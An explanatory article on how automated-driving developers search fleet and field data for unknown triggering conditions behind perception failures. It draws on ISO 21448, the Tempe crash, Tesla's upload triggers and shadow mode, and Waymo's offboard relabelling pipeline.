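# Searching fleet and field data for unknown causes of perception failure in automated driving

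## What triggering conditions are and why fleets are searched for them

In automated driving software, perception is the part that uses machine-learned models to turn signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a likely path. Perception can fail even when every component of the car works as its makers intended, because the car encounters a situation they did not plan for. Manufacturers, researchers and regulators look for such situations, which they cannot yet describe, in fleet and field data: clips that cars upload, moments when drivers take over, near misses, and crash reports.

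A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-known example. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB. Radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the vehicle's lane, according to Fortune's 2019 report on the board's findings. But the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to a board document quoted by NBC Boston. Its classification of Herzberg switched between "vehicle",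 "bicycle" and "other", and it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported.

The sensors worked, but the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the board (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019).

### The standard's vocabulary

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), the international standard for failures of this kind, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition acts on a functional insufficiency, a weakness already in the system. That weakness may be an insufficiency of specification, where the design leaves something out, or a performance insufficiency, where the technology reaches a limit such as the range of a sensor. If the weakness is in one element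 of the system, such as the perception software, the immediate result is an output insufficiency, or output error, such as a missed object, a ghost object or a wrong prediction. One or more output insufficiencies then contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

In the Tempe crash, the triggering condition was a person crossing with a bicycle away from a crosswalk. The functional insufficiency was that the specification did not cover such pedestrians. The output insufficiency was that the system kept changing its label for the person and predicted the wrong path, and the hazardous behaviour was that the car drove on.

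The distinction between these terms matters when searching records, because a record usually shows the outcome but not what triggered it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. A clip of the event shows a sign and a braking car, but engineers still have to work out whether the cause was low sun, the shape of the sign or the curve of the road.

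A separate family of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a flipped bit in memory, a deadlock or a dead sensor. Safety monitors on the car often detect faults automatically, but they don't detect an insufficiency, because the software still passes its own checks. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) classified more than 2,500 disengagements (ends of automated mode during testing) that companies had reported to California for 2021. They found that insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio is rough because companies described the causes in varying detail and often ambiguously.

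Fault analysis can also miss a component that affects safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hands-off highway function whose perception software checks that conditions are suitable before drivers may let go of the wheel. The function was not classed as safety-critical under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible. Yet even when no component has failed, the software can wrongly classify the road as suitable and let drivers take their hands off the wheel just when they need to steer.

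### Four groups of scenarios and three clauses

ISO 21448 classifies the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the usual numbering of the four resulting categories.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
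| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3 holds the unknown hazardous scenarios, and most of the work is moving scenarios out of it. Discovering a scenario moves it to Area 2, and engineers then change the system until the scenario belongs in Area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this sequence for simulation, where a generated layout counts as an Area 3 discovery if it makes the navigation software breach its safety limits. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common Area 3 scenario that ends in a severe crash can carry more risk than thousands that are rare or mild.

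Three clauses of the standard are relevant to field data. Clause 7 requires a systematic analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Developers can use field experience in this analysis, including accident data from onboard recorders, but Reichenbächer and colleagues classify this as a recommendation ("can"), not a requirement ("shall"). Clause 11 requires developers to demonstrate, with sufficient confidence, that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria. The standard sets no number for that risk but suggests 16 methods for evaluating it, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

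Clause 13, which covers the period after release, requires developers to define a field monitoring process before they sell the system, because previously unidentified insufficiencies and triggering conditions may emerge later, and because traffic rules and surroundings change. Events worth capturing include emergency reactions by the system and unexpected driver takeovers. *The Operation Phase as the Currently Underestimated Phase* (2023) notes that European Union and German rules also require continuous field monitoring of vehicles at the higher levels of automation.

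Together, clauses 7 and 11 require developers to list the triggering conditions they can think of and then bound the risk from those not on the list.

### Why a list drawn up in advance falls short

Some triggering conditions that engineers miss are obvious in hindsight. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Other conditions are combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person, a pole and a stop sign, but they call for different driving. A condition may also be just a changed patch of pixels that engineers have no name for. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in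 Automated Driving Perception* (2023) concludes that nobody can anticipate all rare cases in an open environment, though it adds that not every rare case is hard.

Simulation and closed test tracks do not remove the problem. Koopman (2018) writes in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that each "only tests things you have thought of". This slightly overstates the limits of simulators that vary their scenes at random, but even they can only recombine what somebody has built into them.

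What remains is to drive and see what turns up. How long that takes follows from a short calculation. Suppose a condition occurs at a constant average rate per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The number of encounters then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is exp(−miles × rate). So the probability of at least one encounter is

1 − exp(−miles × rate).

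A condition that arises on average once per million miles has a 63% chance of appearing in one million miles and a 95% chance in three million. For a condition of any frequency, reaching a 95% chance takes about three times the average distance between encounters.

| Average distance between encounters | Chance in 1 million miles | In 10 million | In 100 million | In 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
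| 1 million miles | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 million miles | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 billion miles | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

These figures are for encountering the condition, and failures may be rarer. If a condition arises once per million miles and perception fails in one encounter out of ten, the failure occurs once per ten million miles on average, and a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of observing it.

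The standard's example of a road test uses the same mathematics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how far a vehicle must drive to show with 95% confidence that hazardous behaviour is rarer than some acceptable rate. The distance is −ln(0.05) divided by that rate, again about three times the average distance between occurrences at that rate. If the behaviour occurs even once, the test fails. Engineers may not simply extend the drive, and if the behaviour was severe enough, they must modify the system and start again. The paper reviews ten ways of shortening such tests and finds none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

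The formula's assumptions are optimistic. Real conditions cluster by season, place and time of day, so a fleet that never leaves a desert city may drive a billion miles without encountering snow. A more serious problem is that the number of different conditions is unknown. Koopman's 2018 talk compares two cases. In both, a car encounters one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developers test for a billion miles, which yields about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles, they see about 1% of them. Fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

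The two worlds produce similar total numbers of surprises, but a developer can tell them apart by counting repeats. The statistician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, estimated the total probability of all unseen kinds by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. With 100 kinds, almost none would have appeared only once in the test, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, so the estimate is 99%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to deployed machine learning and extends it to include situations observed too rarely to support a reliable judgement, as well as those never observed. The estimate doesn't identify the unseen kinds, and it works only if somebody recognised each surprise and could tell whether two were of the same kind.

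Large fleets are useful because they accumulate miles quickly. A hundred test cars driving 200 miles a day need about 41 years to cover 300 million miles, while a million customer cars driving 30 miles a day need ten days. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the resulting dilemma, in which uncertainty about a vehicle's safety is the reason to hesitate over deployment, but only deployment can resolve it. Koopman and Wagner would allow release after as much testing as is practicable, if it is reasonable to expect the vehicle to be safe and the developer then investigates every incident, including near misses, rather than waiting for crashes to accumulate. The proposal relies heavily on the developer's good faith, and Koopman and Wagner warn against setting low initial standards on the promise of later updates.

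### From an encounter to a checked fix

Driving past a triggering condition is only the first step in finding it. Company systems differ, but most follow the steps in roughly the same order. Suppose a fleet runs software with the weakness involving yellow clothing.

1. **Encounter.** A car passes a person in a yellow raincoat.
2. **Recording.** The car holds sensor data from the last moments in temporary memory.
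3. **Selection on the car.** An upload trigger, a rule or small classifier on the vehicle, decides whether to save the clip. Cars cannot send everything: Reichenbächer and colleagues list storage, bandwidth and the protection of personal data among the limits.
4. **Upload.** The car transmits the clip to the company.
5. **Review or labelling.** A person, or larger software running on servers, marks what was really in the scene and so exposes the missed pedestrian.
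6. **Diagnosis.** Engineers compare the clip with others to establish whether the coat, the rain or the person's posture mattered. Only now do they have a triggering condition.
7. **Fix.** They add training data, change the specification or restrict where the function may operate.
8. **Check.** They run the new version on the old clip and on fresh cases, and watch the field for a recurrence.

The case can be lost at any stage, and an encounter that matches no upload trigger may leave nothing to review. The last two stages matter too, since Koopman notes that retraining on a failure does not always fix it. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents the company's tools for the later stages. These tools combine semantic reasoning, generative AI and structured validation to identify and resolve rare failures.

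### Who is there to notice

It matters whether a person in the car could have noticed the error, and that depends on the level of automation. The industry classifies these levels on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road and must intervene when needed. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, but a user must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such user within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5, because Level 2 is driver assistance.

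A test fleet carries company staff whose job is to catch the software's mistakes. They know the software is unfinished and can describe afterwards what went wrong, but they can also miss mistakes. The operator in Tempe looked away from the road for an extended period, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, and braked a second after the impact, according to Streetsblog USA.

In a customer fleet, the observer is an owner with no training in the task and little reason to report anything. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running the hands-free Level 2 system BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped at night in the middle lane of a San Antonio highway, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers this crash and one other. Another motorist said that neither the Honda's tail lights nor its hazard lights were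 working, Newsday reported. Neither the Mach-E's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered before the impact, according to Collision Repair Mag. ArcaMax reported that Ford told reporters the board had found no equipment failures. Under the standard, an unlit, stationary car is at least a potential triggering condition, meaning one whose effect nobody has yet established. Because the driver did not react, the data contained no takeover to find, and the crash itself brought the case to light.

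Remote staff can help a driverless car with a confusing scene, but generally only after the software requests help. Koopman observes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. When the software makes an error with high confidence, it doesn't request help, so the company learns of the error from a passenger, a bystander, the police or a later search of its own logs, if at all.

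## Tesla: shadow mode and uploads triggered on the car

Tesla uses its customers' cars to search for perception failures. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is Level 2. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, put the number of vehicles with this software at 1.3 million. Most of what outsiders know about the search comes from his talks, earlier talks by Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the same work, and a patent.

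### The data engine

In the transcript *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Karpathy explains why driving a lot is not enough to train a neural network, which learns from labelled examples. Random images from Tesla's fleet mostly show straight highway, and a network trained on them may predict straight lane lines on a curving residential street. Engineers cannot tell the network which parts of an image matter. They can only correct it by collecting more images of the kind it gets wrong, labelling them correctly and retraining it.

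Karpathy calls this cycle the data engine. Tesla trains a network on an initial set of images and installs it in cars. Software on the car then monitors for signs of error, such as network uncertainty or driver intervention, and uploads the clip. If the clips show that lane detection works badly in tunnels, engineers add them to a set of test cases for checking whether later versions fix the problem. They also request many more tunnel images from the fleet. Annotators label the new images, and the team retrains the network and sends it out again, sometimes in shadow mode, where it runs without controlling the car.

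The cycle contains two searches. The first looks for errors and can find a condition that nobody had listed. The second starts only after somebody has recognised the condition, and it looks for similar scenes to supply the many examples that retraining needs. Tesla has explained the second search in much more detail.

### The bicycle on the back of a car

Karpathy's main example in 2019 was a car carrying a bicycle on its back. When he joined Tesla, the network detected two objects, a car and a bicycle. He called this "kind of correct", but the planning software needs a single object because the bicycle moves with the car.

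In ISO 21448 terms, the bicycle mounted on the car is the triggering condition and the extra object is the output insufficiency. The functional insufficiency is arguably one of specification, since the training data included bicycles and cars but no examples that treated the two as one object. Karpathy did not describe any resulting hazardous behaviour, but a planner that receives a false detection of a cyclist just ahead might plausibly brake for no reason.

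The team took a few images of the pattern and used what Karpathy called "a machine learning mechanism" to search the fleet for similar ones. Cars sent back images of bicycles on the backs of cars. Annotators marked each car and its bicycle as one car, and the retrained detector improved, though Karpathy gave no figures. Annotators have to be careful, because a cyclist riding close behind a car can look much the same from some angles and must be labeled as a separate object.

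Karpathy did not say how Tesla first noticed the double detection, though this is the most important step for anyone interested in unknown conditions. A driver or an engineer watching a screen could have spotted it, or an upload trigger could have flagged it.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla collected images to help its cars recognise stop signs partly hidden by other objects. Engineers trained a detector for such signs on images they already had, then sent it to the fleet with instructions to return similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples.

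### How the classifier on the car works

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent granted in May 2025 on an application that goes back to 2018, describes such a mechanism in detail. It agrees closely with the talks, but it doesn't prove that Tesla's cars work in exactly this way, because a patent covers what a company might build.

Engineers who want images of mounted bicycles, for example, start with a limited set of them, between 100 and 1,000 in the patent, along with images that show no mounted bicycle. They run these images through a copy of the perception network used on the cars. The network processes each image in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. The engineers train a small classifier on the lists from one of the intermediate layers.

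In its simplest form the classifier is one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant called the bias. If the layer produces the numbers h₁ to hₙ and the weights are w₁ to wₙ, then

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + bias.

The list in the patent's example has 1,024 numbers, so the classifier needs 1,024 weights. Scores run from −1 to +1, and a higher score means the image is more likely to show the target.

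Reading an intermediate layer has several advantages over starting from the raw image:

- **Computation.** The car has already calculated the layer's numbers in order to drive, so the classifier adds only a short sum. An image from one of the cameras contains about 3.7 million numbers, going by the resolution in *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on a talk that Karpathy gave in 2021.
- **Few examples.** The perception network has already learned from a huge dataset to respond to wheels, edges and road surfaces. The classifier only has to learn which combination of these responses indicates a mounted bicycle, and a few hundred examples may be enough for that.
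- **Detail.** The final layer keeps only what the network needs for its answer. In the patent's example, the final output has 32 numbers and the layer before it has 64, with more information about the scene. A network whose final answer is "car, bicycle" may still hold some trace, one layer earlier, of how the two are attached.

Different targets may need different layers. Engineers can train classifiers on several layers, test each on held-out examples, and weigh its accuracy against the computation it needs.

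The classifier shares some of the blind spots of the perception network it is meant to improve, which limits its use for finding unknown conditions. If the network responds to an odd object exactly as it does to empty road, the numbers in its layers are the same in both cases, and no choice of classifier weights can separate them. The classifier also depends on the network's version, because in the patent the network on the car matches the one used in training. After a substantial update, engineers would presumably have to retrain the classifiers.

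Tesla can send a classifier to cars wirelessly without changing the software that drives them. The patent's example is a classifier for cobblestone roads that starts returning images within minutes. A car might store 100 classifiers and run 40 at a time. The classifiers can run whether or not the automated function is active.

Each classifier has further conditions. One might accept tunnel images only at dawn and dusk. Another might reduce duplicates by saving at most one image every 30 minutes and none in the first 20 minutes of a drive. If an image meets the score requirement and the other conditions, the car sends it with details such as time, location, weather, speed and software version. According to the patent, location data may be anonymised and users may have to opt in, but Tesla's handling of camera footage has since led to privacy disputes.

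On the server, a person or a more accurate model checks each image and discards those that do not show the target. Annotators label the remaining images, which then go into the much larger training set for the next version of the network.

### What the threshold trades off

A car uploads an image when its score exceeds a threshold. The patent gives 0.5 and 0.7 as example values. A lower threshold catches more true examples but also more false alarms, which use up bandwidth and reviewers' time.

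When the target is rare, false alarms quickly outnumber true detections. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a mounted bicycle and the fleet's classifiers examine 10 million images, so 100 are true examples. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarms per image without the target | True images sent | False images sent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
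| Low | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 60% | 0.001% | 60 | about 100 | 37.5% |

Either setting can be sensible. If a reviewer needs one second per image, the low threshold requires less than three hours of work and finds 30 more bicycles. With a million cars and dozens of classifiers, the same setting could overload the network connection and the reviewers.

The threshold also affects which images the cars send. Images with very high scores tend to resemble the few hundred that engineers started with. An image of a bicycle at an odd angle, or half hidden by snow, is likely to score lower but may teach the network more. The patent partly addresses this by using location. When enough cars have reported the same kind of object at the same place, the server can instruct other cars nearby to send their images regardless of their classifiers' scores. Some of those images will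 show the object from angles at which the classifier would have missed it. This works only if the object stays in place, as a tyre lying on a ramp does, so it doesn't help with a moving bicycle.

### The 221 upload triggers

By 2021 Tesla had many more ways of selecting clips. Karpathy described them that June at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* counts 221 hand-written upload triggers. They were all for a single project to estimate the position, speed and acceleration of surrounding objects from cameras alone, without radar. The project took four months, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), and produced a dataset of one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

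Accounts of the talk name only some of the 221 triggers. TechTalks mentions disagreement between cameras, disagreement between camera and radar, tunnel entrances and exits, and cars with objects on top. Su Qingtao, in an article for the Chinese outlet 42HOW, adds detection boxes that shake from frame to frame. The table includes these triggers and a few kinds from the 2019 talk and the patent. Su also discusses several of the triggers' weaknesses, covered below.

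| Upload trigger | Can it find a condition nobody had in mind? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar disagree | Yes | Objects that both sensors miss; cars without radar |
| Cameras disagree with each other | Yes | Objects that only one camera can see, and errors the cameras share |
| A detection flickers or its box shakes | Yes | Steady errors |
| The network is uncertain | Yes | Confident errors |
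| The driver acts differently from the software's plan | Yes, if the driver noticed and reacted | Errors that do not change the driving |
| Hard braking | Yes, but ordinary traffic causes most of it | Hazards that the driver did not see |
| Later events contradict a prediction | Yes, within the things the network predicts | Objects never detected at all |
| A classifier recognises a tunnel, debris or a load on a roof | Only by accident; it collects more of a known condition | Everything it was not trained on |

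The rules about disagreement and flicker can find unknown conditions because they describe a symptom without specifying its cause. Before the Tempe crash, the Uber software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. A rule for flickering labels might have saved a clip of an earlier, harmless encounter with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, even though nobody had thought to look for such encounters.

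Disagreement between sensors doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Radar on older Teslas often mistook bridges for obstacles and slowed the car, according to *Tesla Vision*, so a mismatch at a bridge could easily be the radar's error. Tesla resolved such cases on its servers, where larger networks could use frames from before and after the moment. Radar served as a check, and people corrected the results. Tesla then used these auto-labels for training. At about the same time, Tesla began to ship cars without radar, so those cars cannot compare camera and radar output.

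TechTalks reports that someone at the 2021 talk asked Karpathy whether software could invent upload triggers by itself, and he doubted it. He replied that general rules would not represent the actual kinds of error, and that a person has to realise that entering or leaving a tunnel is a challenge. This limits the classifiers, which need a named target, more than the rules about flicker, which need only a symptom. Mobileye now aims to automate the work Karpathy left to people. It says its Meteor system finds failures, forms hypotheses about their causes and tests them by searching its dataset for similar scenes. Such a system can still search only data that cars have already saved and sent.

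### Three uses of shadow mode

People use the term "shadow mode" for several things. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses it for Tesla's whole strategy of selecting data on customers' cars, while *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists shadow mode and event-triggered collection as separate data sources. In all of these uses, software runs without controlling the car, but the uses differ in what engineers compare its output with.

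While a person drives, the software works out what it would have done, so its decisions can be compared with the driver's. *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers* (McLellan, 2021) gives the example of a human who braked when the software would not have. This comparison can find an unknown condition if the driver reacts to something the software missed.

Comparing the software with the driver, however, assumes that the driver was right. As Su points out, drivers make mistakes and drive differently from one another. Someone who lets the car coast to save fuel will disagree with software that would have kept its speed, but the resulting clip is not evidence of a perception failure. Even when the software is wrong, engineers must work out which part of it failed. Perception failed if the software would have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, whereas prediction failed if it correctly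 detected a person beside the road but wrongly expected them to step out.

Perception can also fail without affecting the driving. Su describes software that misses an object for a few frames while a later processing stage smooths over the gap. The plan still matches the driver's behaviour, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the failure. The comparison also misses cases where a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. Some companies look for sudden jumps between the raw detections and the smoothed tracks, but Su reports that this takes a lot of labour.

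One method compares the software's prediction with what happens in the next few seconds. Karpathy's 2019 example was a network that predicts when a car in a neighbouring lane is about to cut in. Tesla collected clips from its fleet in which a car moved into the lane ahead of the Tesla, then automatically labelled the earlier frames, for instance as 1.3 seconds before a cut-in. This produced about half a million images without human annotators.

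Tesla trained the network on these images and ran it on customers' cars in shadow mode. In one clip, the network predicted that a car drifting towards the lane line would cut in, but the car did not. Cars uploaded false alarms like this one and cut-ins the network had missed, and the team added them to the training set. After several rounds, Tesla let the network influence the driving.

This method does not depend on the driver, and the labels take little effort to produce. But software on the car has to detect the other vehicle and the lane to establish that a cut-in happened. If it never detects the vehicle, it records neither a prediction nor an event, so there is no mismatch to find. The method is therefore better at finding errors about the movement of objects the software detects than at finding objects it misses.

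A candidate release can run beside the version in use before it takes control. This is also known as silent testing (*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, 2025). In 2021 Tesla ran its camera-only network this way and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The team collected errors and retrained the network seven times.

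A candidate in shadow mode does not control the car, so its decisions don't affect the frames it sees next. If it would have steered slightly left, the next frames still show the road from where the human steered. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, warned that a network may look excellent when tested against recorded driving and then drive badly. A candidate also cannot cause a crash in shadow mode, so its crash rate can only be measured after release. *Tesla Vision* reports one crash per 5 million miles for the older software and no rate yet for the new software. The new software had covered 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. If the older rate applies to Autopilot driving, new software with the same crash rate would have a 71% chance of covering 1.7 million miles without a crash.

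### Claims that go beyond the record

Before 2019, outsiders could only guess at much of this. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) describes asking experts in the field how much Tesla used shadow mode. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, then answered at the event that the network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off. The transcript also contains the stronger claim that every mile driven trains the network, which is misleading if taken literally. The network runs on the car for every mile, but Tesla trains it on its own computers with the small share of clips that cars upload.

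Later retellings have added details. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* states that each car has two computers and that one of them constantly runs in shadow mode. Elluswamy's 2026 talk contradicts this, at least for current cars, in which both chips hold a copy of the network, check each other and share the work, and either can drive if the other fails. Arrow also turns the bicycle example into a story about software that would hit a car rather than a bicycle, which does not appear in Karpathy's talk. Arrow describes the test cases as a check on whether the human drove badly, but Karpathy described them as a check on whether a fix had worked.

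The speakers in 2019 and 2025 gave no hit rate or precision for any upload trigger. They also did not say how many failures were found through these uploads and how many through complaints, staff or crashes. An outsider would need these numbers to judge the method.

Tesla states in *Article 39*, a dashboard that supports its application for European approval, that it cannot directly divide fleet-wide data by weather, lighting, traffic density or scene complexity. An uploaded clip may include a record of the weather, according to the patent. But engineers who collect failures in fog or low sun cannot calculate how often they occur per mile without knowing how many miles the fleet drove in those conditions. Low visibility is also the subject of a federal investigation into Tesla crashes.

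### What changes with end-to-end networks

Tesla's software in 2019 and 2021 had a separate perception stage that produced a list of objects. An engineer could compare that list with radar or check whether an object disappeared between frames. According to Elluswamy's 2025 talk, Tesla has since switched to one large network with no explicit perception step. The network takes in video and other sensor data and directly produces the next action, which is little more than steering and acceleration.

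The software can still be compared with the driver, since both produce actions, but disagreements have become harder to interpret because there is often no single correct action. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the car crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A human who drove through the puddle would have disagreed with the software, though neither would have failed to see anything. When a perception error does cause the disagreement, there is no list of objects to check for the error.

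Tesla can still have the network produce additional outputs, such as objects, traffic lights, a three-dimensional map of occupied space or an explanation in words. Elluswamy said in 2026 that engineers use these to trace a wrong action to something the network misinterpreted, and that this makes guarantees possible. "Guarantees" seems too strong, because he had said in 2025 that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. The network might detect a pedestrian correctly in the additional output and still not use that information when it steers, or it might miss the pedestrian in that output and still steer correctly. A flickering pedestrian in the output is a good reason to save a clip, but it's weaker evidence of the cause than it was when the planner worked directly from the list.

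The small classifiers are less affected, since an end-to-end network also has intermediate layers. In 2025 Elluswamy listed three ways of collecting data from the fleet: explicit upload triggers, small networks that target particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. All three resemble methods from 2019. He showed rare scenes that cars had recorded during manual driving and noted that they would be hard to stage.

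The test cases have changed more. Tesla has trained another network to simulate how the video from all eight cameras changes with the car's actions. This partly solves the problem with shadow mode, where a new version's steering doesn't affect the video it receives. In 2026 Elluswamy showed a case where the car came too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, and the car passed at a greater distance.

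Replays of this kind also guard against what Elluswamy called whack-a-mole, where a fix for one failure causes another. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper that cites Tesla's data engine, argues against the habit of repairing models after they fail and calls for tests to come first. Tesla now creates some scenes in advance, for example by making a car in a recorded highway scene cut across the lane. But an engineer has to decide what to insert, so these scenes test the software only against dangers that somebody has already imagined.

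## Waymo and Motional: relabelling logs afterwards to expose what the car missed

Tesla can compare its software with the driver, but a driverless car has no driver whose reaction might reveal a mistake. Engineers can instead compare what the car detected with the results of a second perception system, which processes the recorded drive afterwards on servers. This method is called offboard (or offline) perception, and Tesla used it to produce auto-labels for training. The robotaxi company Waymo published an influential design for such a system in 2021, and its competitor Motional has described how it uses one to find errors.

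### Why a later look is better

Onboard perception has to produce an answer within milliseconds, on a computer that cannot cost too much or drain the battery. Offboard perception has no such limits, so it can use larger models and analyse the same scene several times.

Later frames can settle what was unclear at the time. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) gives the example of distant lights at night, which might be an oncoming car or street lamps. Offboard software can check frames from a few seconds later to tell which. Similarly, a truck seen from behind could be almost any length, but the software can use later frames in which the car overtakes the truck and its side is visible.

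Lidar benefits especially from combining views. One scan records only the surfaces that face the sensor, and a distant car may return just a few points. If software aligns all the scans taken while driving past a parked car, the points form a much more complete shape.

### Waymo's pipeline, step by step

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe a lidar-only pipeline in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*. They tested it on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 driving sequences, each about 20 seconds long with ten lidar frames per second.

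1. **Detection.** A neural network draws a 3D box around each vehicle or pedestrian in a frame, using that frame and the four before it. It repeats the analysis with the scene rotated to ten different angles and combines the answers.
2. **Tracking.** A tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame and matches the predictions to the new boxes. The linked boxes form a track.
3. **Gathering points.** The software uses the car's known position to place all frames in one coordinate system. It then cuts out the lidar points in and just around each box of a track.
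4. **Sorting by motion.** A simple classifier decides whether a vehicle stayed still throughout the sequence, based on how much its box moved. It is right more than 99% of the time. The pipeline treats all pedestrians as moving, because even people who stand still move their arms and heads.
5. **Refining static objects.** For a parked car, the software merges the points from every frame and fits a single box to them.
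6. **Refining moving objects.** A moving car's points would smear if merged in the same way. A network instead takes the points from five neighbouring frames, along with a much longer sequence of the object's boxes, and corrects the box in the middle frame. It then moves on to the next frame.

Tracks with fewer than seven usable measurements skip the last three steps. Relabelling the log afterwards therefore does little to improve the label for a person visible for half a second between two parked cars.

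To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with reference labels. A box is correct if the volume it shares with the reference box, divided by the total volume the two cover, reaches a threshold. Average precision summarises the detector's precision across hit rates, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Vehicles, 70% overlap | Vehicles, 80% overlap | Pedestrians, 50% overlap | Pedestrians, 60% overlap |
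|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar (onboard) | 60.3 | 27.7 | 60.1 | 40.4 |
| PV-RCNN (onboard) | 70.5 | 39.2 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| Waymo's detector, one frame | 74.6 | 43.3 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Waymo's detector, five frames and ten rotations | 79.7 | 49.4 | 81.8 | 60.6 |
| Full offboard pipeline | 84.5 | 57.8 | 82.9 | 63.7 |

Tracking and refinement, the steps that use later frames, account for the difference between the last two rows. They add more than eight points for vehicles at the strict threshold but only one point for pedestrians at the loose one. Using later frames therefore improved the fit of boxes more than it helped find missing pedestrians, which makes sense because refinement works only on objects the detector has already found.

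Qi and colleagues also asked three experienced labellers to relabel each of five sequences, then scored the labellers' and the pipeline's vehicle boxes against the dataset's published labels. With 70% overlap required, the labellers scored 86.5 and the pipeline 85.4. With 80% required, the scores were 60.5 and 56.9, and the wider gap was mostly due to the pipeline's errors in height. The pipeline scored slightly higher than the labellers when boxes were compared from above, which ignores height. The labellers' boxes overlapped the published ones by only about 81% on average, so the published labels are a somewhat imprecise standard. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used the same five sequences to measure how far boxes were from their true positions. Offboard errors were similar to human ones, and those of a baseline onboard detector were clearly larger.

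### Later systems

Detecting, tracking and refining is still the usual approach, according to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026). Some newer systems add camera images or use general-purpose image models.

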